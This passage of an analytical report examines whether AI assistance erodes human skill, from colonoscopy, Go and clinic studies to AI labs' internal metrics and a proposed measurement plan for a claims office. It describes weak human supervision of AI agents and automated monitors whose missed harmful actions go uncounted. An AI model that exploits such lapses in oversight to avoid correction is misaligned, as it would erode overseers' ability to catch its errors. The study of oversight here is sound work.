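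The suspension also affected workload. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may have missed more growths because they were tired or hurried. But screening examinations had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

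*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference abstract covering 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital, offers some indirect evidence on tiredness. Without AI, doctors found adenomas about as often late in their working day (40.9%) as early (39.4%). With AI, the rate fell from 49.9% early in the day to 39.9% late. However, tiredness within a day isn't the same as tiredness from months of extra patients. The best evidence on whether the Polish doctors hurried would be how long they spent looking as they withdrew the camera, but as Zhou points out, the Polish study has no data on this.

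She also notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to AI. If staff tended to reserve the days with AI for patients who seemed likely to have growths, the rate on the other days would fall even if the doctors were as good as ever. But this can't explain the whole fall. Moving patients between days doesn't change the overall rate, and the two later groups combined had a rate of 24.0%, 4.5 points below the rate before AI.

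The combined rate doesn't establish deskilling either. In earlier trials, AI raised detection by about eight points on average, yet in Poland the rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Perhaps the patients in early 2022 had fewer growths, and the AI partly offset the drop in detection on the days it was on. Or perhaps the doctors searched less carefully on all days, and the AI partly offset that. Both explanations fit the three rates in the table. To separate them, the researchers would have needed records from Polish centres that had no AI in the same months, since the suspension of screening would have affected those centres too.

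The fall was also uneven. The centre with the highest detection rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the one with the lowest went from 21.7% to 20.9%. Among the doctors, the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's change was small enough to be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the later examinations without AI but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop in detections. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may have exaggerated the drops at the best centres, but it should also have raised the rates at the weaker centres, and those fell slightly.

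Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for a box might search the screen less actively when the AI is off. In a laboratory study by Troya and colleagues, which both Zhou and the Polish researchers cite, people's eyes travelled less across the image when they had AI. A habit like this might fade soon after doctors stop using the AI, but they would have to relearn a lost skill.

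Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later evidence from colonoscopy

The closest thing to a replication so far found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) 5 mm or larger.

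| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The figure in Poland was 0.69, below this interval, so a loss that large would probably have shown up. A fall of up to about five percentage points is still possible. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

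After the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, the less experienced doctors' odds in the last phase were almost the same as at the start. Their unadjusted average suggests that they kept more than half of their improvement, but this is mostly because the three who had started with the lowest rates did few examinations in that phase. These doctors were also gaining experience throughout, and there was no comparison group that worked without AI. They might have improved more without it, in which case they lost some learning even though their rate stayed steady.

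The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI completely, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If the fall in the Polish study came from a habit of waiting for the AI's box, it may have been temporary.

Three years of records from a Japanese hospital also show no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 examinations in rooms with AI with 2,356 similar ones in rooms without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better over time, and weaker ones stayed about the same. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, so this doesn't show that AI caused the improvement. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents the results as reassuring but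 notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI.

The detection rate has another problem. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that the AI may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say that the numbers are small and that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so an unrecorded difference between the patients is a more likely explanation. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer.

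*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. This suggests that AI may help doctors learn, but the Polish study included only six doctors.

### Records that suggest people learn

Customer-support work offers a cleaner test than colonoscopy, because the AI sometimes broke down. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents at a software company. An AI that suggested replies during customer chats raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15%. When outages stopped the suggestions without warning, agents who had been using the AI still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, and the gain was larger for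 those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

Agents couldn't choose when an outage happened, so they couldn't save their easy chats for it. The result makes it unlikely that the AI helped only by typing for them. It also counts against the idea that relying on an AI's suggestions always makes people perform worse without them. But the outage analysis measured how long chats took, and an agent who has memorised a good reply can send it quickly without judging whether it suits the customer. Many of the agents were also new to the job, so they had more to learn from the AI than a doctor with 28 years' experience.

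Professional Go games give much better evidence about the quality of decisions. Go is a board game in which computer programs overtook the best humans in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used one of these programs to score 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move the program would have made. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after the programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and those moves tended to be good.

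Players study with the programs but compete without them, so this is an improvement in unaided skill. A slow earlier trend wouldn't explain such a sudden rise. Other changes in professional Go around the same time could also have contributed, since there was no group of professionals without access to the programs to compare against. The scoring rewards players for choosing the moves a program would choose. That is reasonable in Go, where the programs are far stronger than any human, but in an insurance office it would mean scoring reviewers by how often they agreed with the AI.

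A third record comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues describe a study of nearly 40,000 visits. It tested an AI that read clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a red alert if it found a serious problem. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the AI. Clinicians' first entries, written before they saw any alert, triggered a red alert in about 45% of visits at the start of the study and about 35% by the end.

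Since the clinicians wrote these entries before the AI responded, they can't have been copying its advice for that patient. They seem to have learned from earlier alerts. What they learned is less certain, because the same AI gave the alerts and assessed the entries. Some clinicians may have learned to make better decisions, while others may have learned which details to write down to avoid an alert. Penda also coached its staff in using the tool, which could have improved their work. And because the clinicians knew the AI would check each entry, the result doesn't show how they would do without it.

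In Go and at Penda, people made their own attempt before they saw the AI's output, and could learn from the difference. In colonoscopy, the box appears while the doctor is still looking, so it can replace part of the search. This difference in timing may be why the records differ. The support agents are an exception, because they got suggestions before they replied and still improved. The jobs also differ in so many other ways that only a trial varying the timing within one job could confirm this explanation.

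### What pilots keep and what they lose

Some parts of a skill may fade more than others. Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

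Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that pilots can keep the skill by following what the automation does, though weaker pilots may also find it harder to pay attention. The study tested the pilots only once, so it doesn't show how good they had been before. The evidence on manual control is mixed. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cite a later study in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

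The order in which skills fade could mislead an office that uses AI. If a reviewer in the claims office still writes clear letters and navigates files as quickly as ever, her manager may conclude that nothing has changed, even if she has become worse at spotting inconsistencies in the evidence.

### Is a lost skill a loss?

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is less sure that losing skills matters. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, he says that without a stethoscope, many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart the way eighteenth-century doctors did, but few people regret that. Most of us have likewise let our mental arithmetic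 decline because we have calculators.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters about the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend more of her attention on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

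The invented claims office shows how strong this side of the argument can be. In result B, reviewers are right in 81% of cases with the AI and 64% without it, while colleagues who never had the AI are right in 72%. If the AI is unavailable for a fraction *q* of the claims, the AI users' overall accuracy is 81 − 17*q*. This falls below 72% only if *q* is greater than 9/17, so the AI would have to be down more than half the time for the office to be less accurate than if it had never adopted it. That comparison assumes that mistakes during an outage do no more harm than other mistakes. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that a cyberattack could suddenly leave clinicians without AI, and it would be dangerous for everyone's skills to fail at once in a hospital under attack.

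The argument also holds only if people do better with the AI than they did before they had it. Allan Tucker, another of the experts there, imagines someone asking "who cares if more cancer is identified". But in the Polish figures, doctors with the AI found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. Unless the patients had changed, those centres lost some unaided performance and gained nothing in return. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about six per 100 examinations, so the missed growths may have been mostly minor. However, the study was too small to rule out even a halving of that number.

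The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the case against letting skills fade in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She described factories and power plants where machines did the routine work and human operators watched, ready to handle situations the designers hadn't been able to automate. When operators have to step in, something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than the old routine demanded. But they have had little practice, because the machines have been doing the work. Watching doesn't prepare them well either, since people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens.

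Bainbridge's argument applies only to some tools, and it is strongest when recognising a mistake takes the same skill as doing the job. If the AI used in a colonoscopy puts a box around a harmless fold, the doctor can look at it and dismiss it. But if the AI misses a growth, no box appears, and only a doctor who is still searching on her own will find it. With a calculator, the usual mistake is a mistyped number, and a rough idea of the right answer is enough to catch it.

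A tool that rarely fails also gives people less practice, so how often it fails matters less than it may seem. Suppose the claims office gets a new AI that is right 99% of the time and so makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims. A reviewer in good practice catches 50 of them, one whose skill has faded catches ten, and neither overrules the AI when it is right. The office then makes 40 more errors with the second reviewer than with the first. If these are small overpayments, they hardly matter next to the roughly 3,000 errors that reviewers working alone would have made. If some of them leave a family without the money to repair their home, the office has good reason to keep its reviewers in practice.

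Practising without the AI can also do harm, however. If the reviewers decided 500 of the 10,000 claims without it, at their old accuracy of 70%, they would make 150 errors where the AI would have made five. The office would add 145 errors to prevent 40. The office would do better to have reviewers practise on closed files. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation.

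An office could also decide that the reviewer's checks aren't worth keeping and let the AI settle claims alone, as it could have done with the fake hotel reviews. Her fading skill would then matter little for individual claims, but someone would still have to notice if the AI got worse. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial about the Polish study, tells Rosenbluth that AI differs from the stethoscope in this respect. Developers train an AI on data from one period, and its performance can change as the world does, so it needs human supervision as long as it is in use. If the supervisors have lost the skill, or never had it, they may depend on the AI's own answers to judge whether it is still working.

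Bainbridge saw that this problem can take a generation to appear. The operators of her day had learned to run their plants by hand before the plants were automated, but their successors would not have that experience. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas decades before AI, so their records can't show how well a doctor who had never worked without it would search.

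## What do AI laboratories and employers measure now?

A decline in skill can go unnoticed for years if nobody measures it. AI laboratories ought to be among the first to notice one, because their staff use the newest systems earlier and more heavily than almost anyone else. But most of the figures they publish about their own work describe what the AI does and contain little information about the people supervising it.

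### Code written by AI

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research doubted an early version of that claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers reviewed and accepted.

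Careful review lowers the share of code written by AI. Suppose an AI proposes 900 lines and engineers write another 100. AI has written 90% of the code if the engineers accept everything, but only 60% if they reject 300 bad lines and replace them with 300 of their own. A company that treated this share as a target would therefore be rewarding people for accepting bad code.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) was more critical of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, calling it weak evidence about risk because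 of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

### Research led by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records.

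Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two limitations that Anthropic acknowledges: laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, and AI systems may be evaluating work that AI produced. A larger problem for measuring judgment is that AL4 only requires a human to supervise, so a researcher who examines every result and one who skims the summary would probably both count.

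In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its own goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

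OpenAI also tracks how often people intervene. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic has a similar measure and reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year.

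Counting interventions comes closer to measuring judgment than counting lines of code does, because somebody has to decide that the AI needs help. But interventions can fall because the AI has improved or because people have stopped noticing its mistakes. The invented figures below are for an engineer who supervises 100 tasks and intervenes only when she spots a mistake.

| | Tasks with a mistake | Interventions | Mistakes missed |
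|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Later, if the AI has improved | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Later, if she checks less carefully | 40 | 15 | 25 |

Interventions halve in both cases, but missed mistakes halve in one and more than double in the other. The models improved a great deal that year, so better AI probably explains much of the fall in interventions at Anthropic. The company would need to count missed mistakes separately to find out whether supervision also weakened.

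Anthropic's figures on monitoring have the same gap. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and Mint reports that automated monitoring blocked about one in every 47,000 of their decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed, or whether the people who read those cases judged them well.

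### Comparing Claude's choices with a researcher's

One of Anthropic's tests examines human judgment, though it is designed to measure Claude. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had pursued a direction that set the work back. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It judged the model's step better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best model of April 2026.

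Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. In 127 other moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won about 20% of the time. If every decision were one of these two types, a model that won 64% of the time when the researchers' decision was poor and 20% when it was strong would win more than half the time overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were poor.

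Another weakness is that the judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of Claude's suggestion, which nobody had carried out and which might also have failed. The researchers' choices also stay fixed while the models change, so a rising score can't show whether the researchers are getting better or worse. Anthropic could use the same design to measure that by giving its staff new research problems, some with Claude and some without.

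Newer publications are mostly about the speed of AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises its main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses using pretraining loss to help decide when laboratories should slow down. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of its training, so it would be the same whether or not the people overseeing the model were attentive.

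### What engineers say about their own skills

Anthropic has also asked its engineers about their skills. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, then interviewed 53 of them and examined records of how staff used Claude Code, its coding tool (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

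Some employees worried about losing deeper technical skills, including those they need to supervise Claude. One engineer said that when output is so easy to produce, it gets harder to take the time to learn something. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior, and only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. Another compared his growing trust in Claude to his use of Google Maps, which he first used only for unfamiliar routes and now uses on his daily commute. His growing trust could mean that he has learned Claude is reliable or that he has simply stopped checking its work.

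These accounts show what to test, but they can't establish whether anyone's skill has declined. An engineer who is losing the ability to recognise bad code will find it harder to notice the loss, and one who worries about losing it may be checking more carefully than her colleagues. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins by asking for the respondent's name, which may discourage people from admitting to their employer that they no longer understand their code. It also relies on their memory of how much of their work involved AI a year earlier, and records the answers only in bands 20 percentage points wide.

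Some engineers told Anthropic that junior colleagues now ask them fewer questions. OpenAI reports that fewer people attend the sessions where researchers get help with their experiments, and treats this as a sign that agents have removed a bottleneck. That may be right, but senior colleagues who answer questions also learn what the other person doesn't understand. Without those conversations, a company loses an informal test of judgment that took no extra effort.

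### Counting good habits

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) records whether users showed 11 behaviours, such as questioning the model's reasoning or pointing out missing context, in nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. The framework behind it lists 24 behaviours, but the other 13 happen outside the chat. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a program, users were somewhat less likely to question its reasoning or check its facts.

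That warning is useful because polished work may get less scrutiny than it needs. But visible behaviour is an imperfect sign of judgment. In the invented claims office, one reviewer might ask the AI to explain every refusal and then accept whatever explanation it gives. Another might read the policy herself, see that the AI is wrong and reject its advice without typing anything. Only the first would get credit for questioning the AI's reasoning. As with edits, people may do more of whatever their manager counts. The behaviours would be better evidence of judgment if people who showed more of them also caught more seeded errors.

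Anthropic analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from some 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Records of such sessions have a related limitation, because they can show what people achieve with Claude but not what the same people could do without it.

### What other employers track

Audit firms have particular reason to monitor judgment, because their clients pay them for it. In 2025, the Financial Reporting Council reviewed the largest UK firms' use of automated tools, including AI. But it found that the firms generally tracked how much staff used the tools without formally monitoring the effect on audit quality.

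In software, the company that doubled its output set a target for merged pull requests, and only outside researchers' analysis showed how far human review had fallen behind. Law firms commonly record hours because they bill for them. In its 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to verify the output, and how much they should check depends on the tool and the task. This requires lawyers to exercise judgment, but a firm can make every lawyer check AI output without learning how many errors they catch.

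Medicine has an advantage because some hospitals were measuring doctors' decisions long before AI arrived. A hospital that already tracks adenoma detection rates could look for a decline without designing a new test, if it reports examinations with and without AI separately. Penda Health went further by having independent physicians look for errors in a sample of visits, but only as part of a study.

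### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

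These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU law that took effect that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance but not storm damage claims, so it probably wouldn't cover the invented office's AI.

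The Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how well people oversee the AI. Providers must state how accurate the AI is, but not how accurate people are when using it or what share of its errors they catch. An employer could train its staff on automation bias without knowing whether they accept fewer wrong recommendations afterwards. Providers do have to show that people can oversee the system effectively, and a trial with deliberately inserted errors would be much better evidence of this than a description of the system's override controls.

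### Why measurement lags behind use

Cost is part of the explanation. Once software labels AI-written code, it can automatically calculate what share of the code AI wrote. If two experts each spend half an hour on each of 50 claim files, the office has used 50 hours of its most expensive staff's time, and it still doesn't know how the reviewers would do without the AI.

Commercial interests also affect what companies measure and publish. AI companies sell systems that do more of the work, and a rising share of AI-led research makes those systems look powerful. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.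 That evidence concerned the pace of research, but a company might be just as reluctant to publish evidence that its engineers had become worse at finding errors.

The laboratories have supported some research on the subject. Anthropic published the trial in which programmers learned less with AI, and Google paid for the trial with patent lawyers. But Anthropic tested programmers it had recruited for the study and Google tested lawyers at outside firms, so neither trial shows how AI has affected the companies' own staff. Employees may not welcome such tests either, since a low score could keep them from being promoted.

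The lack of a baseline may be the hardest obstacle to remove. If the claims office had given everyone the AI on the same day without testing anyone first, it could not compare its reviewers with their own earlier scores or with colleagues who don't have the AI. Taking the AI away from some reviewers now would show how well they work without it and whether they improve with practice, but not how good they would have been if they had never used it.

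The office can recover part of the baseline from old files if it kept claims that its reviewers decided before it adopted the AI. Experts could score those decisions blind, alongside new ones that the same reviewers make without the AI. The comparison would be imperfect because the reviewers are older, and storms and policies may have changed. It also works only for reviewers who were there before the AI, and fewer of them remain each year.

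## How could an organisation measure judgment without stopping the work?

An office that hasn't introduced its AI yet can still collect the baseline that most employers lack. Suppose the claims office is in that position, and its 40 reviewers will make 8,000 decisions a week once they have the AI. The plan below is an illustration with invented figures. It combines seven methods because no single method is enough to answer every question.

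| Part of the plan | Amount | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | About 1,000 scored decisions and one unaided test, before the AI arrives | How good were reviewers before? | How they would have changed anyway |
| Blind review | 75 files a week | Were the decisions sound? | Errors that the experts share |
| Answer-first cases | 80 a week | Do reviewers tell right advice from wrong? | How they treat advice when they haven't answered first |
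| Withheld cases | 400 a week | How well do they decide everyday claims without the AI? | Why their accuracy has changed |
| Seeded errors | 80 a week | Do they notice when the AI is wrong? | Whether they would notice subtler mistakes |
| Unaided test | 20 closed files each, twice a year | How well can they decide when they try? | How hard they try on an ordinary day |
| Outcome log | Every claim, as results arrive | Do reviewers and experts share a mistake? | Wrong refusals that nobody appeals |

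Reviewers handle the other 93% of claims as usual. If the office can delay the full rollout, it should give the AI to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers six months before the rest, who serve as a comparison group during that time. The calculations below are for the whole team once everyone has the AI.

In the unaided test, half the reviewers get one set of files and half get another. They swap sets at the next test, so both tests use the same files but no reviewer sees a file twice.

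### How many cases, and who scores them

Withholding the AI in 5% of cases gives 400 unaided decisions a week, or ten per reviewer. Detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 70% to 67% takes about 3,800 of these decisions in each period by the usual sample-size formula, so each period would need to last about nine and a half weeks.

That assumes every reviewer changes by the same amount. In reality some will get worse while others improve, and 95 decisions by one person reveal less about the team than 95 decisions by different people. With *R* reviewers whose individual changes have a standard deviation of *s*, the number of cases in each period becomes:

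*n* = [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / [(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²/7.84 − *s*²/*R*]

If *s* is four percentage points, the office needs about 5,800 cases, or fourteen and a half weeks. If *s* is seven points, no number of cases is enough, because 40 people are too few to reveal such a small average change.

The larger problem is that somebody has to work out the right answers. If two experts each spend half an hour on every file, 3,800 files take 3,800 hours. Few offices would pay for that much work, which would keep ten experts busy full-time for the whole nine and a half weeks.

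The office could settle for detecting a six-point fall, as in result B. That takes just over 1,000 cases in each period, or 40 a week over six months. Each week, the experts would also score 25 ordinary decisions and ten answer-first cases in which the reviewer and the AI disagreed. The total is 75 files a week, which would occupy about two full-time experts.

So the office could measure unaided accuracy by withholding the AI on only 40 claims a week. The other 360 withheld claims are mainly for practice. Reviewers in this office take twice as long without the AI, so each spends four hours instead of two on ten withheld claims. Across the team, the extra time equals the hours of two full-time reviewers.

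Some regulators already require about this much practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status. Operators who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Ten withheld claims a week would give a reviewer 52 hours of practice a quarter, close to the operators' 56 to 60. However, nobody knows how much practice claims reviewers need.

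### Hidden tests in a working laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center has run hidden tests in its everyday work for years. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division prepared mock evidence, such as blood with a known alcohol content, and submitted it as if it came from the police. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 mock cases and reported spotting only 51. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was neater than they expected from a police officer.

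The laboratory started with one section in 2015 and added others over several years. It aimed for mock cases equal to 5% of each section's completed work. Five people ran the programme alongside other duties, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that it needs at least two full-time staff. The analysts' results were all satisfactory, but the tests exposed faults in procedure. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added another check.

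The claims office plants errors in only 1% of cases because its AI already makes about 1,600 real mistakes a week. The planted errors mainly reduce the scoring that experts have to do.

### Reading the results together

Each measure can change for several reasons, so the office should look at them together. In this table, "up" and "down" mean changes too large to be due to chance, and unaided skill is measured against a comparison group if the office has one.

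| Assisted performance | Unaided skill | Handling of advice | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Steady | Growth | Whether the claims have become easier |
| Up | Down | Steady | A better AI is hiding a loss of skill | The AI's accuracy by itself |
| Up | Up | Self-reliance down | Reviewers have learned but defer more, which may be right if the AI has improved | Seeded errors caught and right advice rejected |
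| Steady | Up | AI reliance down | Reviewers know more but overrule too much good advice | Cases where they disagreed with the AI |
| Down | Steady | Self-reliance down | Over-reliance, or a worse AI | The AI's accuracy by itself |
| Down | Down | Steady | Harder claims, or a general loss of skill | Routine and hard claims separately |

The second row is the easiest for a manager to misread. Suppose the office gets a better AI, assisted accuracy rises from 81% to 90%, and unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. The gap between assisted and withheld cases grows from 11 points to 26, so the AI seems more than twice as useful. Nine of the 15 extra points come from better assisted decisions, but the other six come from reviewers getting worse without the AI. The manager might even decide that the AI is too useful to withhold, and so end the measurement that revealed the reviewers' decline.

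Gan and Gan produce the same pattern in a simulation of organisations that check work for errors. While the automated checker was working, people caught 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the weakest. When the checker first failed after a long period of working, the organisation with the best one caught 21.5% of errors, and the one with the weakest caught 75.0%. With a better checker, extra human skill reduced errors by less while the checker worked, so the organisation spent less on keeping people in practice.

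These figures come from a model, not real workplaces. The simulated managers took into account the full consequences of every error, so they weren't being careless. The organisation with the best checker still missed fewer errors on average across working periods and outages (8.8% compared with 15.0%). Letting skill fade may therefore be reasonable, as long as nobody still relies on those people as a backup.

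Retraining staff once an outage begins would be too late to prevent the first errors. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, skill fades by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required level until then, staff must start with about 37% more skill than they need.

An organisation can also compare reviewers' scores on the unaided test with their scores on the withheld cases. If reviewers score 72% in the test but 64% on withheld claims of similar difficulty, they probably still have the skill but aren't using it in their daily work. Less time pressure or a change in habits might help them more than training would.

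### A team of ten

A ten-person team would get 100 withheld cases a week. If reviewers' individual changes again have a standard deviation of four points, the team can't reliably detect a three-point average fall, no matter how long it waits. It could detect a ten-point fall with about 400 cases in each period. Scoring those cases over six months would take an expert about two days a week.

Evidence can build up slowly in a small team. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock cases in five and a half years at Houston's firearms section, which had 11 examiners over that period. The examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match. But if each case counts as one test, 51 cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

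A small team should therefore keep the outcome log and the unaided test, and share test files with similar teams elsewhere. It can use answer-first and seeded cases mainly for discussion. A reviewer who accepted a planted error can explain what she checked, which is useful even when the team has too few cases to estimate a rate.

### Work without right answers

When strategy or research work has no agreed answer, a team can't calculate accuracy or reliance ratios. It can still ask outside experts to compare pairs of memos without knowing which were written with AI. But if the team writes 60 memos a year, 15 of them without AI, the margin of error on the difference in quality is about 0.6 standard deviations. The patent lawyers' AI-assisted drafts improved by less than 0.4 standard deviations, so the team could easily miss an effect of that size.

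An organisation that can't stop the work has to rely more on asking people to defend their reasoning. In Legal 500's *AI Is Changing How Lawyers Learn. That Can Be A Good Thing* (2026), a lawyer suggests that a partner should ask a junior what she asked the tool to do and how she checked the citations, because the partner can learn more about the junior's judgment from her answers than from the memo. Yao, in *AI makes measuring work performance a lot trickier. How do companies adapt?*, proposes that performance reviews ask how someone used AI to make a better decision and how they spotted a mistake in its output. Both proposals are opinions, and neither writer tested whether people who give good answers also make good decisions. Since people can rehearse their answers, a manager should ask about a memo picked at random and compare the person's answers with the decision record they wrote before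 using the AI.

Some parts of such work have right answers. If a strategy memo assumes that a competitor will raise prices by June, the team can record how likely the memo's author thinks that is and score the forecast later. Someone can also plant a mistake in a research brief, such as a sales figure from the wrong year, to see whether the team catches it. A team that does well on these tests could still choose a poor strategy, but it would know whether its members check facts and judge probabilities well.

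### Would withholding the AI harm customers?

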